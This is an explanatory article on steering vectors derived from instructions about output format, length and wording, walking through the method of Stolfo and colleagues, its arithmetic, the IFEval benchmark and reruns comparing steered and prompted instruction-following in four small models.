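# Steering vectors derived from instructions about output format, length and wording

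## What is a steering vector made from an instruction?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model is writing, to change what it writes. This does not change the model's training or the prompt. Researchers can obtain such a vector in many ways, one of which starts from an ordinary written instruction.

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) make a steering vector by comparing requests with and without an instruction. For example, they pair "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with "List some facts about Lionel Messi, ensuring the output is valid JSON". (JSON is a text format of labelled fields, brackets and quotation marks that programs use to exchange data.) They run the model on both versions and subtract its internal state on the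 first from that on the second. Both requests are about Messi, so that content should more or less cancel out, leaving a difference related to JSON. They average the differences over many such pairs to get a steering vector for that instruction. They then test the vector by adding it while the model answers a new request that doesn't mention JSON.

If adding the vector reliably produced JSON, it could replace the written instruction. The main question is whether a vector can do this for JSON or any other constraint on the form of an answer. Real requests also tend to carry several constraints at once, so it matters whether vectors for "be brief" and "use only lowercase letters" still work when applied together. It also matters which constraints no vector can impose, and when steering is so strong that the text becomes incoherent. The Messi pair only illustrates how the vector is made. JSON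 turned out to be one of the harder cases. Without the written instruction, Stolfo and colleagues ended up steering for it in only one of their four models.

A steering vector has modest practical advantages over a written instruction such as "answer in JSON", which takes almost no effort to write. A researcher can turn a vector up or down, whereas a written instruction is either present or absent. The vector also takes up no room in the prompt, and models tend to drift away from a written constraint as their answer gets longer. However, *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that steering methods still struggle to outperform prompting, so there is little reason to expect vectors to replace prompts. The scientific reason for using them seems stronger. Researchers can often find a pattern inside a model that accompanies some behaviour without knowing whether the model uses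 it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes adding the pattern and watching the output as among the most direct ways to tell whether it causes the behaviour or merely correlates with it.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The usual account of these layers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes something from a token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, it holds 1,600 numbers for every token. After the last layer, the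 model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Training sets the model's weights, and steering does not change them. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can add a vector to the stream too, and the later layers then process the sum.

An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A direction in that space is an arrow of length one. The projection of an activation onto a direction is a number that measures how far the activation extends along the arrow. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In two dimensions, for example, the projection of the activation (3, 4) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Adding 2 times the direction changes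 the activation to (4.2, 5.6) and raises its projection to 7. The multiplier, 2 in this example, is the steering weight, usually written c. Real steering does the same thing with lists of a thousand entries or more.

This method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, a guess that a feature such as "the answer is in German" corresponds to roughly the same direction in the model's activations whatever the request is about. If the guess were wrong for some instruction, the average difference for that instruction would mix different directions, and adding it should have little effect or make the output worse. Stolfo and colleagues treat it as an open question whether models represent specific instructions this way, and they note studies suggesting that some features are not linear.

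The models in these experiments wrote by greedy decoding, which means they always output the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt therefore gives the same text, so any difference between a steered and an unsteered answer comes from the vector. The experiments mainly used four instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests: Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 in versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. All four are small and old by the standards of 2026. The base versions of the two Gemma models, which have learned only to predict text, were used only to test whether a vector from a tuned model also works in its base version.

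### From "Love" minus "Hate" to specific instructions

The idea of adding a difference between two prompts comes from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), who named it activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Earlier researchers had steered models with a separately trained classifier or searched for a suitable vector by gradient descent, which is slow. Turner and colleagues needed only two short runs of the model. They recorded its activations on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", multiplied the difference by a weight, and added the result to the activations of another prompt at one layer. Without the vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult; with it, the model called the other person beautiful. With a vector for weddings, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings in more than 90 percent of completions at the best layer, against about 2 percent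 without it. One version of the paper claimed the best results to date in making text less toxic and in turning negative sentiment positive. A later version drops that claim and reports that, on posts from the internet forum /pol/, activation addition lowered toxicity by 6 percent, compared with 37 percent for the best competing method, and made the text considerably less fluent.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than one way. To reduce this noise, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one for the wanted behaviour and the other for its opposite. The averaged difference was then added at every token after the user's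 prompt. The seven behaviours were broad and included sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and a preference for immediate reward. The effects were often large, but not always present. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the vector for accepting correction by humans raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, while the sycophancy vector slightly lowered that of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. The family of methods has since grown. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), its members differ mainly in the number of contrast examples, in the layer and token position from which they take activations, and in whether they transform the result further. Stolfo and colleagues also used the averaged difference, but to test whether it could steer a model to follow instructions such as "use at most three sentences" rather than to show a broad trait.

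### Format, length and wording

Here, as in the work of Stolfo and colleagues, an instruction is a self-contained constraint on the output that could accompany many different base queries. A base query is the request itself, such as "list some facts about Lionel Messi", which people would ordinarily also call an instruction. Stolfo and colleagues sort these constraints into three families.

Format instructions govern how the answer looks, such as whether it is in JSON, bullet points or all capitals, avoids commas, or is wrapped in quotation marks. Stolfo and colleagues also count the language of the answer as format, reasoning that "answer in German" changes the surface of a text but not its content, though they concede that language is not strictly a matter of format. Length instructions set how much the model may write, for instance "Answer using at most three sentences". Wording instructions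 require or forbid a particular word.

Many instructions about format, length and wording contain a blank, such as X in "include the word X" or N in "use N bullet points". The value that fills the blank is the instruction's argument, and each value gives a different instruction. A trait such as sycophancy has no such blank, so one vector may be enough for it. Arguments are a problem for a method that works by averaging, because it is unclear what information about the number could remain after averaging over requests for three, five and eight bullet points. This is the main way in which moving from traits to instructions involved more than changing the examples.

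In other respects, instructions are the easier target for a clean causal test, most obviously because a program can check whether a text follows them, for example by looking for commas. By contrast, Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the sycophancy of answers from 1 to 10, and Turner and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge the topic of a text. Such judges can be wrong, and their errors can correlate with the way steering changes the style.

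The other advantage is that the constraint does not change the content of the request. If a vector for weddings makes a model talk about weddings in reply to a question about tax, the same output counts as both successful steering and a failure to answer. A request for facts about Messi has the same correct answers when it also asks for capital letters. An experimenter can therefore check separately whether the output meets the constraint and whether it still deals with the request, and can catch a vector that meets the constraint by ruining the answer. The separation is not perfect, because a one-sentence answer has room for fewer facts than a ten-sentence answer, with or without steering.

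### IFEval and the two test settings

The constraints and the programs that check them come from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) to measure how well models do what the prompt asks. It uses 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as word counts, forbidden words, a title in double angular brackets and a fixed closing phrase. Zhou and colleagues avoided instructions like "write with a funny tone" because two readers may disagree about whether a response follows them. To make the 541 prompts, they attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to a base prompt, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the phrasing, and then checked the prompts by hand. In 2023 GPT-4 followed about 84 percent of the instructions on the strict count and PaLM 2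 Small about 56 percent, so models did not yet reliably follow such simple instructions when the work on steering began. There are now harder successors; *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) names FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench, which have more varied constraints and combine them in more complicated ways.

Even a program can give the wrong result when it checks whether an answer follows an instruction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the line in bold has done what the user wanted, but the asterisks that mark bold type make a plain string comparison fail. They therefore offer a loose score alongside the strict one. The loose score applies the check to eight versions of the answer (the original, versions without asterisks, without the first line or without the last line, and every combination of these removals) and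 counts the instruction as followed if any version passes. This allows an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" before the JSON, but it also passes some answers that ought to fail, such as one that is over the word limit until its first line is removed. Stolfo and colleagues use the loose score for format. They are more worried that steering can exploit a different gap, because the check for "use several sections" looks for section headings and ignores whether there is anything under them.

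Stolfo and colleagues needed the same request with and without a constraint, but IFEval prompts have their constraints written into the text. They had GPT-4o remove the constraints to produce base queries, and add single constraints back where they needed pairs. For testing, they used 163 IFEval prompts on format and 203 on wording. IFEval has too few comparable length instructions, so they wrote their own, adding limits of one to five sentences to 200 base queries.

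Stolfo and colleagues then ran each test in two settings. In the no-instruction setting, the prompt contains only the base query. The unsteered model still meets the constraint sometimes by chance, since a short answer may have no commas, for example. Any improvement over that rate must come from the vector. For length, this setting has no limit to meet, so they just measure how long the answers become. In the with-instruction setting, the prompt also contains the constraint, and the vector is applied in addition to it. The unsteered model often complies already, which leaves less room for improvement, and the practical interest lies in the cases where the written instruction alone failed.

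Testing whether a vector can replace an instruction requires comparing the steered model without the instruction to the unsteered model with it. If the steered model beats chance without the instruction, the vector carries some information about the constraint and the model can act on it. This is a causal finding, but a vector could beat chance by a wide margin and still work far less well than the instruction it came from.

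## How is the vector computed and added?

Computing the vector takes only a little arithmetic and two runs of the model for each pair of prompts. Most of the work is writing the pairs, then choosing where in the model to add the vector and how strongly.

### Building the pairs

Stolfo and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove the constraints from IFEval prompts, giving it a list of the constraints in each prompt and one fixed example of the task. For example, one prompt asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in 300 words or more, without commas and with at least three highlighted sections. After the constraints are removed, it asks only for a summary.

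Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o add each format instruction, one at a time, to every base query, with an example of the same type of constraint as a guide. They then dropped any combination that also occurs in the test set, so they never compute the vector for "no commas" from a request on which they later test "no commas". This left about 450 examples for each format instruction.

The two prompts in each pair differ only in the intended instruction if GPT-4o edited them correctly. In one example from the paper's appendix, the version of the Raymond prompt that asks for bullet points still asks for 300 words or more, but the base query does not. The difference between those two prompts would contain some of "write at length" along with "use bullet points". Averaging across pairs would mostly cancel leftover instructions that are rare and varied, but one that recurs systematically would end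 up in the vector.

Instructions about length and wording can be added as a short sentence at the end of the base query, without rewriting it. For length, Stolfo and colleagues added phrases such as "Be concise" to 50 base queries. For each keyword, they took 20 random base queries, often on unrelated topics, and added a request to include the word.

### Averaging the differences

For each pair, Stolfo and colleagues record the residual stream at the last token of both prompts. In an instruction-tuned model, this is usually the marker that opens the model's turn. For base models, they end the prompt with "A:". Since the last token is the same in both prompts, the difference in activations must come from what the attention layers have carried over from earlier tokens, which in one prompt include the instruction. The model predicts the first token of its answer from this position, and Stolfo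 and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the state there also affects the rest of the answer.

Write xᵢ for the activation on the i-th base query at some layer, and xᵢ⁺ for the activation on the same query with the instruction. With N pairs, the average difference v and the steering direction u are

v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ),  u = v / ‖v‖  (equation 1)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, so u has length one.

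Suppose activations had only two dimensions and there were two pairs. The base queries give (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the versions with the instruction give (3, 5) and (3, 3). The differences are (2, 5) and (4, 3), and their average is v = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). Neither difference points exactly along u, but their deviations from v are opposite and cancel in the average.

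### How far to push

Scaling the vector to length one discards how strongly the instruction moved the activations. Stolfo and colleagues restore this information with a target, z̄, the average projection onto u of the activations when the instruction is present. In the example, (3, 5) projects to 5.8 and (3, 3) to 4.2, so z̄ = 5.

Now the model processes a new request without the instruction, and its activation at the chosen layer is x. The weight c should bring the projection of x + cu up to z̄. Because u has length one, u·u = 1, and the projection of x + cu is x·u + c. Setting this equal to z̄ gives

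c = z̄ − x·u  (equation 2)

If x = (1, 2), its projection is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so c = 5 − 2.2 = 2.8. Adding 2.8 times u changes the activation to (2.68, 4.24), which projects to 1.608 + 3.392 = 5. The component at right angles to u stays the same, so steering does not change what the model represents in those directions at this layer. Adding the raw average (3, 4) instead would give a projection of 7.2, which overshoots the target of 5. The weight c can also be negative. For example, an activation of (3, 6) already projects to 6.6, so equation 2 gives c = −1.6.

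Stolfo and colleagues add cu at one layer and at every token position, to counter the model's drift away from instructions in long answers. Under equation 2, the weight varies from token to token while the target stays fixed. They measured that target only at the last token of the prompt, so it may not suit a token in the middle of a sentence. Heyman and Vandeputte object that a written instruction affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, and they learn a weight for each token instead.

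Recent evidence suggests that steering every token may also be unnecessary. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models at only the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four. Two of their five tasks concerned format: after solving a maths problem, the model had to put its final answer in a LaTeX box or leave it in plain text. The short intervention often kept much of the control of full steering and reduced accuracy less, even though the formatted answer came long after the steering had stopped. Part of the reason may be that steering strongly at one position can have the same effect as steering weakly at many. If a later token pays equal attention to ten positions, adding the vector at one of them with strength 1 contributes as much to that attention head's output as adding it at all ten with strength 0.1, provided the attention weights do not change.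 The early steering could also work through the text, as when a model steered towards refusal writes "Sorry" and then continues from that word. Zhu and Zhu leave open which of these explains the lasting effect. Their format tasks also depend only on the final answer, whereas a single token anywhere can break a ban on commas, so there may be a better case for continued steering with constraints of that kind.

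Of the three families, only format uses equation 2 directly:

| Family | Base queries per vector | Steering weight | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | about 450, some of them held back for validation | equation 2 | searched for each instruction, model and setting |
| Length | 50 | set by hand, with several values tried | 12 in Phi-3 Mini, 16 in Gemma 2 9B |
| Wording | 20 per keyword | searched around the average from equation 2 | searched together with the weight |

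For wording, equation 2 sometimes gave a weight too small to change the output, particularly in Gemma 2 2B. Stolfo and colleagues therefore averaged c over many inputs and used the average as a starting point. In Phi-3 Mini, the average was about 42 at layer 26 and 52 at layer 28, and they tried weights of 40, 60, 80 and 100 at layers 24, 26 and 28. They scored these combinations on 276 questions written by GPT-4o, each paired with a word likely to appear in its answer.

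### Choosing a layer

Equation 1 gives a different direction at every layer but doesn't determine which one to use. For each format instruction, Stolfo and colleagues tried a subset of the layers on a small validation set. At each of these layers, they generated answers of up to 384 tokens with the steered model and counted how many passed the program's check.

The highest score alone would be a poor guide, because a vector can satisfy the check by ruining the text. For example, the vector for "put a title in double angular brackets" sometimes made models repeat the opening bracket over and over. To find such failures, Stolfo and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure each output's perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to a model. A perplexity of 2.5 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing between 2.5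 equally likely ones.

Very low perplexity here is a warning that the text may be repeating itself, although people usually take low perplexity as a sign of fluency. Once a phrase has occurred a few times, GPT-2 assigns a high probability to another repetition. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/30 to each of the first 10 tokens of an answer, which is a perplexity of 30. If the answer then falls into a loop and GPT-2 assigns 0.9 to each of the next 90 tokens, the perplexity of the whole answer drops to about 1.5, which is lower than that of ordinary prose.

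Stolfo and colleagues rejected a layer if even one validation output fell below the threshold, which they set at 2.5 for format and 4 for wording. Base models sometimes repeat themselves without steering, so for them a layer failed only if steering made such outputs more common. A higher threshold rejects more layers, including some that would have worked. The filter detects repetition but does not catch fluent factual errors.

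From the remaining layers, they chose the one with the highest validation accuracy, or the earliest in a tie. If no layer did better than the unsteered model, they did not steer. When the prompt left out the written instruction, the search found a usable layer in only 29 of the 48 combinations of four models and twelve non-language format instructions. It never found one for using several sections, ending with a set phrase, or answering with one of a few fixed replies. In Phi-3 Mini, some layer did raise accuracy for "several sections", but the perplexity check ruled it out. Averages over all format instructions therefore include many answers produced without steering.

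The layers that did work differ widely. In Phi-3 Mini without the written instruction, the search chose layer 10 for avoiding commas, 18 for lowercase and 28 for capitals. These numbers are weak evidence about the model, because the validation set had only eight prompts per instruction. Validation accuracy could change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, and one lucky answer could decide which layer was chosen. When Heyman and Vandeputte reran the published code without the written instruction, their format accuracy was within two points of the original for Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 9B, but about six points higher for Mistral 7B and nine points higher for Gemma 2 2B. The procedure seems broadly reproducible, though small differences between its scores probably mean little.

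### Disobeyed instructions and the number of examples

Stolfo and colleagues average over all their pairs, including those in which the model would have ignored the instruction. They acknowledge that this may weaken the vector, and suspect that it causes the small weights for wording. Suppose the two-pair example had a third prompt whose instruction had little effect on the model, so that its activation projected to only 0.5. With the same u, the target z̄ would fall from 5 to 3.5, and every later push would be weaker. Including a word unrelated to the request is probably harder for a model than writing in capital letters, which would make the problem worse for keywords.

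One remedy is to let the model answer each prompt, check the answers and discard the failures. Stolfo and colleagues skipped this step. Heyman and Vandeputte did filter their examples, and also removed most incoherent answers, but one of their baselines suggests that filtering is not enough. For this baseline, they trained a constant vector for a single layer on the filtered answers and added it with a weight of 1. Without the written instruction, Phi-3 Mini followed 11.6 percent of the format instructions with steering and 11.9 percent without it. The same method raised Mistral 7B from 6.8 to 19.0 percent. These results do not isolate the effect of filtering, because the baseline also differs from the method of Stolfo and colleagues in how it obtains the vector and sets the weight.

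The number of examples may matter less than it seems. If the request-specific part of each difference is random and independent, the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a vector from 450 pairs has about a fifth of the noise of one from 20. Stolfo and colleagues found 20 pairs sufficient for keywords but did not systematically study how the number affects the result. Adding pairs also doesn't reduce errors that all the pairs share, such as a constraint that GPT-4o regularly failed to remove.

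### Is the last input token the right place to read?

Stolfo and colleagues fixed in advance the position at which they read activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *Where Steering Signals Come From* by varying only the source text and the reading position. The text was a prompt asking for a behaviour, an answer showing it, or both together. They read activations either at the last token or as an average over all tokens. They turned these activations into vectors in up to five ways, including difference-in-means, and added the vectors only while the model was writing.

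The experiment used Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all instruction-tuned, and 20 target behaviours. Eleven were things to mention, such as coffee or cats, and seven were styles, such as angry or full of emoji. The other two were refusing to answer and giving nonsensical answers. Each vector came from 16 prompts. Another language model judged whether an answer showed the behaviour and was still readable, and its verdicts agreed with independent labels in 87 percent of 400 sampled cases. The scores below are success rates averaged over the three models, with the best layers and strength for each condition:

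| Text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Steering vectors work best when computed from activations at the last token of the prompt, which is the position Stolfo and colleagues use. They work worst when computed from answers that show the behaviour. Ye and colleagues explain that at the end of the prompt, the model has processed the instruction and is about to produce the behaviour, while after the answer it may have nothing left to prepare.

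This explanation does not easily account for the score of 0.426 for averages over prompt and answer together. Ye and colleagues argue that a model writing in an angry style is still preparing more angry text halfway through, so such an average also includes states of preparation. To test this, they computed a direction from states just before the behaviour and removed it from the vectors made from prompt and answer. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. In tasks that end as soon as the answer appears, such as giving the opposite of "big", states from just before the answer steered far better than averages over text that contained it.

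Ye and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on the subtraction in equation 1. The model's state just before the behaviour also contains the question and the chat format. To remove these, they subtracted the state the model reaches on matched text, which has the same final question and the same opening words of the answer but nothing that calls for the behaviour. With averaged vectors in Gemma, success was 0.288 with no subtraction, 0.601 after subtracting examples of neutral or contrary behaviour, and 0.863 after subtracting the matched text. The other two models showed the same order. Stolfo and colleagues subtract the same request without its instruction, which is close to the matched version, so these results are fairly good support for their use of pairs.

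The support for the last input token is weaker than the averages suggest. Averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better than using the last prompt token in Qwen (0.527 against 0.506), and also in Gemma with difference-in-means, the method Stolfo and colleagues use (0.786 against 0.767). Ye and colleagues found that the last prompt token kept its advantage when they chose layers and strengths on separate questions, but in that check they compared it only with answers alone, the weakest kind of source, and not with the average over prompt and answer. None of the 20 behaviours is a constraint on format or length, except arguably the use of emoji. The last input token therefore seems a sensible default, since it works clearly better than finished answers alone and doesn't require generating an answer to compute the vector. Whether it is the best place to read an instruction such as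 "answer in JSON" remains untested.

Any single token may also hold too little of a written instruction's effect, since the model can attend to the instruction's own tokens at every step of its answer. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports that directions meant to separate one ethical framework from another recovered only about a tenth of the effect of prompting when added at one place in the model. Copying over the final prompt token's states at every layer did not change this result. The paper concludes that the instruction acts through its own token positions. If the same holds for format and length, a vector read from the last token could miss most of the written instruction's effect, even if that token is the best single place to read.

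## Can a vector produce a format when nobody asks for it?

A vector can produce some formats when nobody asks for them, but much less reliably than a written instruction. Stolfo and colleagues gave four models requests that didn't mention format and checked each answer for one constraint. Without a vector, about 10 percent of the answers met the constraint by accident. With the vector for that constraint, about 30 percent did. With the written instruction and no vector, 60 to 90 percent did.

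The test prompts cover twelve kinds of format instruction, plus instructions to answer in a given language. There are 163 prompts, so a rise from 10 to 30 percent means about 33 more passes.

A rise of this size is unlikely to be luck. Stolfo and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where steering changed the outcome. If steering fixed 20 answers and spoiled 5, the test would calculate how often 25 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly, which is about 0.4 percent of the time. They call a gain significant if this figure is below 1 percent, and in the no-instruction setting the gains were significant for all four models.

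### A rerun of the experiment

Heyman and Vandeputte reran the published code in 2026 and also measured how well the same models followed the written instructions without steering. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed. The "original" column gives Stolfo and colleagues' figures as Heyman and Vandeputte list them, and the other columns give new measurements.

| Model | No vector, no instruction | Vector only (original) | Vector only (rerun) | Instruction only |
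|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 14.1 | 19.8 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 28.9 | 30.8 | 85.7 |

The rerun confirms the main result, but "about 30 percent" is too high to describe all four models. The original figure for Mistral 7B is 14.1 percent, and its rerun figure is also well below the others.

Different ways of averaging may explain some of the gap between the original and the rerun. Heyman and Vandeputte average over instruction types, so a type with few prompts counts as much as a type with many. The original figures probably weight every prompt equally, since 30.1 and 14.1 percent match 49 and 23 passes out of 163. The choice of layers may matter too. For "no commas" in Phi-3 Mini, the original search selected layer 10, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte list layer 21 as the best for the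 method.

The rerun also gives an estimate of how much of the written instruction's effect the vector reproduces. In Phi-3 Mini, the instruction raises accuracy by 60.6 points, from 11.9 to 72.5 percent, and the vector raises it by 17.1 points, which is 28 percent as much. The share is 51 percent in Gemma 2 2B, 24 percent in Mistral 7B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Being good at following written instructions does not seem to make a model easier to steer. Gemma 2 9B is clearly the best of the four at following them, yet steering takes it only about as far as Phi-3 Mini, though four models are too few to say more than that.

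### Averages that include unsteered answers

These averages understate the effect of a vector when the method uses one, because they include instructions for which the layer search found no usable layer. In Phi-3 Mini, only seven of the twelve format instructions had a vector. If those seven each gained 30 points and the other five gained nothing, the average gain would be 17.5 points. That is close to the gain in the rerun, although the real average also includes languages.

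The average should include the unsteered answers if it is meant to show whether vectors could replace format instructions in general, because the method doesn't help a user of Phi-3 Mini who wants JSON. But including them understates how strongly a vector acts when there is one.

Heyman and Vandeputte also calculated the results without the five types of instruction that take an argument, which one averaged vector cannot supply: several sections, bullet points, highlighted passages, a number of words in capitals, and a set closing phrase. This leaves the following percentages:

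| Model | No vector, no instruction | Vector only (rerun) | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 7.1 | 34.0 | 67.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.6 | 39.9 | 67.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3 | 22.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.4 | 32.1 | 85.4 |

Most of the accidental passes disappear, presumably because instruction-tuned models often use bullet points and bold type without being asked. The vector's gain over chance therefore rises in every model, to 27 points in Phi-3 Mini, 38 in Gemma 2 2B, 19 in Mistral 7B and 29 in Gemma 2 9B.

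Even so, the gap between the vector and the written instruction changes by less than two points in three of the four models. In Phi-3 Mini, it shrinks from 43.5 to 33.6 points. Missing arguments are a problem for the instructions that have them, but they can't be the main reason the vector falls short overall. The method can also be improved, since Heyman and Vandeputte do much better on the same test when they learn how strongly to steer each token.

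### Which formats respond to steering

The results vary greatly by format. Stolfo and colleagues list the layer they chose for each instruction, model and setting, and leave the entry empty where they did not steer. The next table gives the number of models, out of four, in which the search found a usable layer.

| Instruction | Without the written instruction | With the written instruction |
|---|---|---|
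| All capitals | 4 | 4 |
| All lowercase | 4 | 3 |
| Some words in capitals | 4 | at least 3 |
| No commas | 4 | 3 |
| Bullet points | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted passages | 4 | 3 |
| Quotation marks around the answer | 3 | 3 |
| JSON | 1 | 3 |
| Title in double angular brackets | 1 | 0 |
| Several sections | 0 | 3 |
| Set closing phrase | 0 | 3 |
| One of a few fixed replies | 0 | 0 |

These counts show where steering helped at all during validation, not how much it helped.

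The vectors worked best for instructions to write in capitals or lowercase. For both instructions, the vector alone made Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B comply more often than the written instruction alone did. Part of the reason may be that a single capital letter fails the lowercase check. A model given only the written instruction can produce one in a long answer, while the vector pushes towards lowercase at every token. Stolfo and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also report a large improvement in Phi-3 Mini for highlighting parts of the answer with asterisks.

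A model can satisfy each of the six instructions that responded to steering in all four models through a tendency that recurs throughout the answer, such as preferring lowercase letters, avoiding commas or starting new lines with a bullet. The instructions at the bottom of the table mostly require specific text in a specific place, or a structure that stays coherent from beginning to end. Adding the same direction at every token seems better suited to the first kind of constraint. The quotation-mark instruction fits this explanation less well. It requires one mark at the start of the answer and another at the end, yet the search found a usable layer for it in three models.

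#### Languages

A request for a language, like a request for lowercase, applies to every word of the answer. Stolfo and colleagues searched for a usable steering layer for each of 19 languages in four models, a total of 76 combinations. In the no-instruction setting, they found one for 46 combinations: 17 in Gemma 2 9B, 13 in Phi-3 Mini, 9 in Gemma 2 2B and 7 in Mistral 7B. German, Portuguese, Russian, Italian, Finnish and Bulgarian had a usable layer in every model. Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Thai had one only in Gemma 2 9B, and Gujarati and Punjabi had none in any model.

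A vector may be able to switch a model only into languages that the model already writes well, which would explain why the largest model had the most usable layers. The layer search can't confirm this because it can't distinguish a weak vector from a model with little ability in the language. In Phi-3 Mini, for example, steering towards Gujarati helped when the prompt asked for Gujarati but not when the prompt didn't ask for it.

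The list of chosen layers also doesn't match the test languages. It has no entry for Kannada, Korean or Nepali, which are test languages, and it has entries for Finnish, Italian and Vietnamese, which are not. Heyman and Vandeputte found only 14 languages with both training and test examples, so they used those. The layer counts for all 19 languages are therefore a poor guide to the language part of the test score.

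Mistral 7B probably did so badly overall because its vectors worked less often on the test prompts. The layer counts do not explain the result. Mistral 7B had a vector for seven of the twelve format instructions, the same number as Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B. It had the fewest usable layers for languages, but Gemma 2 2B had only two more and scored about twice as high.

#### Why JSON failed

Without the written instruction, Mistral 7B was the only model in which the search found a usable layer for JSON.

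The check does not seem too strict about how the model presents its JSON. The instruction allows the model to put the JSON in a markdown code block, and the loose score allows an introductory line before it. The rest of the answer must be valid JSON, so an otherwise correct answer fails if it is missing a bracket or quotation mark.

The vector also seems related to JSON, because in Phi-3 Mini it makes tokens such as an opening bracket and "json" more likely. Producing valid JSON is much harder, because the model has to organise its whole answer into labelled fields, close every bracket in the right order and then stop.

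Validation answers were limited to 384 tokens, while the final test allowed 2,048, and the shorter limit may have made JSON steering look worse than it was. JSON that breaks off before its last bracket is invalid, so a steered model could have failed while writing correct JSON. The same problem would affect any constraint on the end of an answer, including the closing quotation mark and the set closing phrase. The limit is probably not the whole explanation, because the search found a usable layer for JSON in Phi-3 Mini and both Gemma models under the same limit when the written instruction was present.

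In those three models, the vector helped with JSON when the prompt already included an instruction to use it, but did not produce JSON by itself. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at layers after 13, the layer selected in the search, lowered accuracy and made the text worse.

#### Failed vectors and instructions with no room to improve

An empty entry in the list of layers can mean two very different things. The difference is clearest for titles and fixed replies, because the models followed both instructions almost perfectly when they were written in the prompt.

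Without a written instruction, the vector failed to make the models produce a title or a fixed reply, although they were able to. With the instruction, the search again found no usable layer for either, but there was almost nothing left to improve. Likewise, with the instruction present, the search found a usable layer in only 21 of the 76 combinations of model and language, because the models usually answered in the right language already.

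The title vector sometimes made models repeat the opening bracket. This seems to have happened because its weight was too large, not because of what it represents. A smaller weight than the one from equation 2 might have produced a title followed by a normal answer, but Stolfo and colleagues did not test this.

A fixed reply is harder to produce by accident. In one example, the answer must be exactly "My answer is yes.", "My answer is no." or "My answer is maybe." Without the instruction, nothing in the prompt suggests this wording, so the vector would have to supply it. A plain "Yes" would be a sensible answer to the question but not one of the allowed replies.

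Some entries are empty even though the vector had an effect. The entry for "several sections" in Phi-3 Mini, for example, is empty because the perplexity filter rejected the layer. For many other empty entries, the list alone does not show whether the vector did nothing or damaged the text.

### Adding the vector to the written instruction

Stolfo and colleagues also added vectors when the prompt already contained the instruction. They saw a noticeable gain in two of the four models, although only the gain in Phi-3 Mini passed their significance test. The rerun by Heyman and Vandeputte shows the same division between the models:

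| Model | Instruction only | Instruction and vector (original) | Instruction and vector (rerun) | Gain in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 78.6 | 81.7 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 76.1 | 79.0 | 12.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 86.6 | 88.7 | 3.0 |

Two models had small gains, for different reasons. Gemma 2 9B already followed most instructions, so it could gain at most 14.3 points, and steering removed about a fifth of its failures. Mistral 7B had the most room to improve, since it failed 38 percent of the time, but steering removed only about 2 percent of its failures. Its vectors were weak in both settings. In Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B, steering removed roughly a third of the failures or more.

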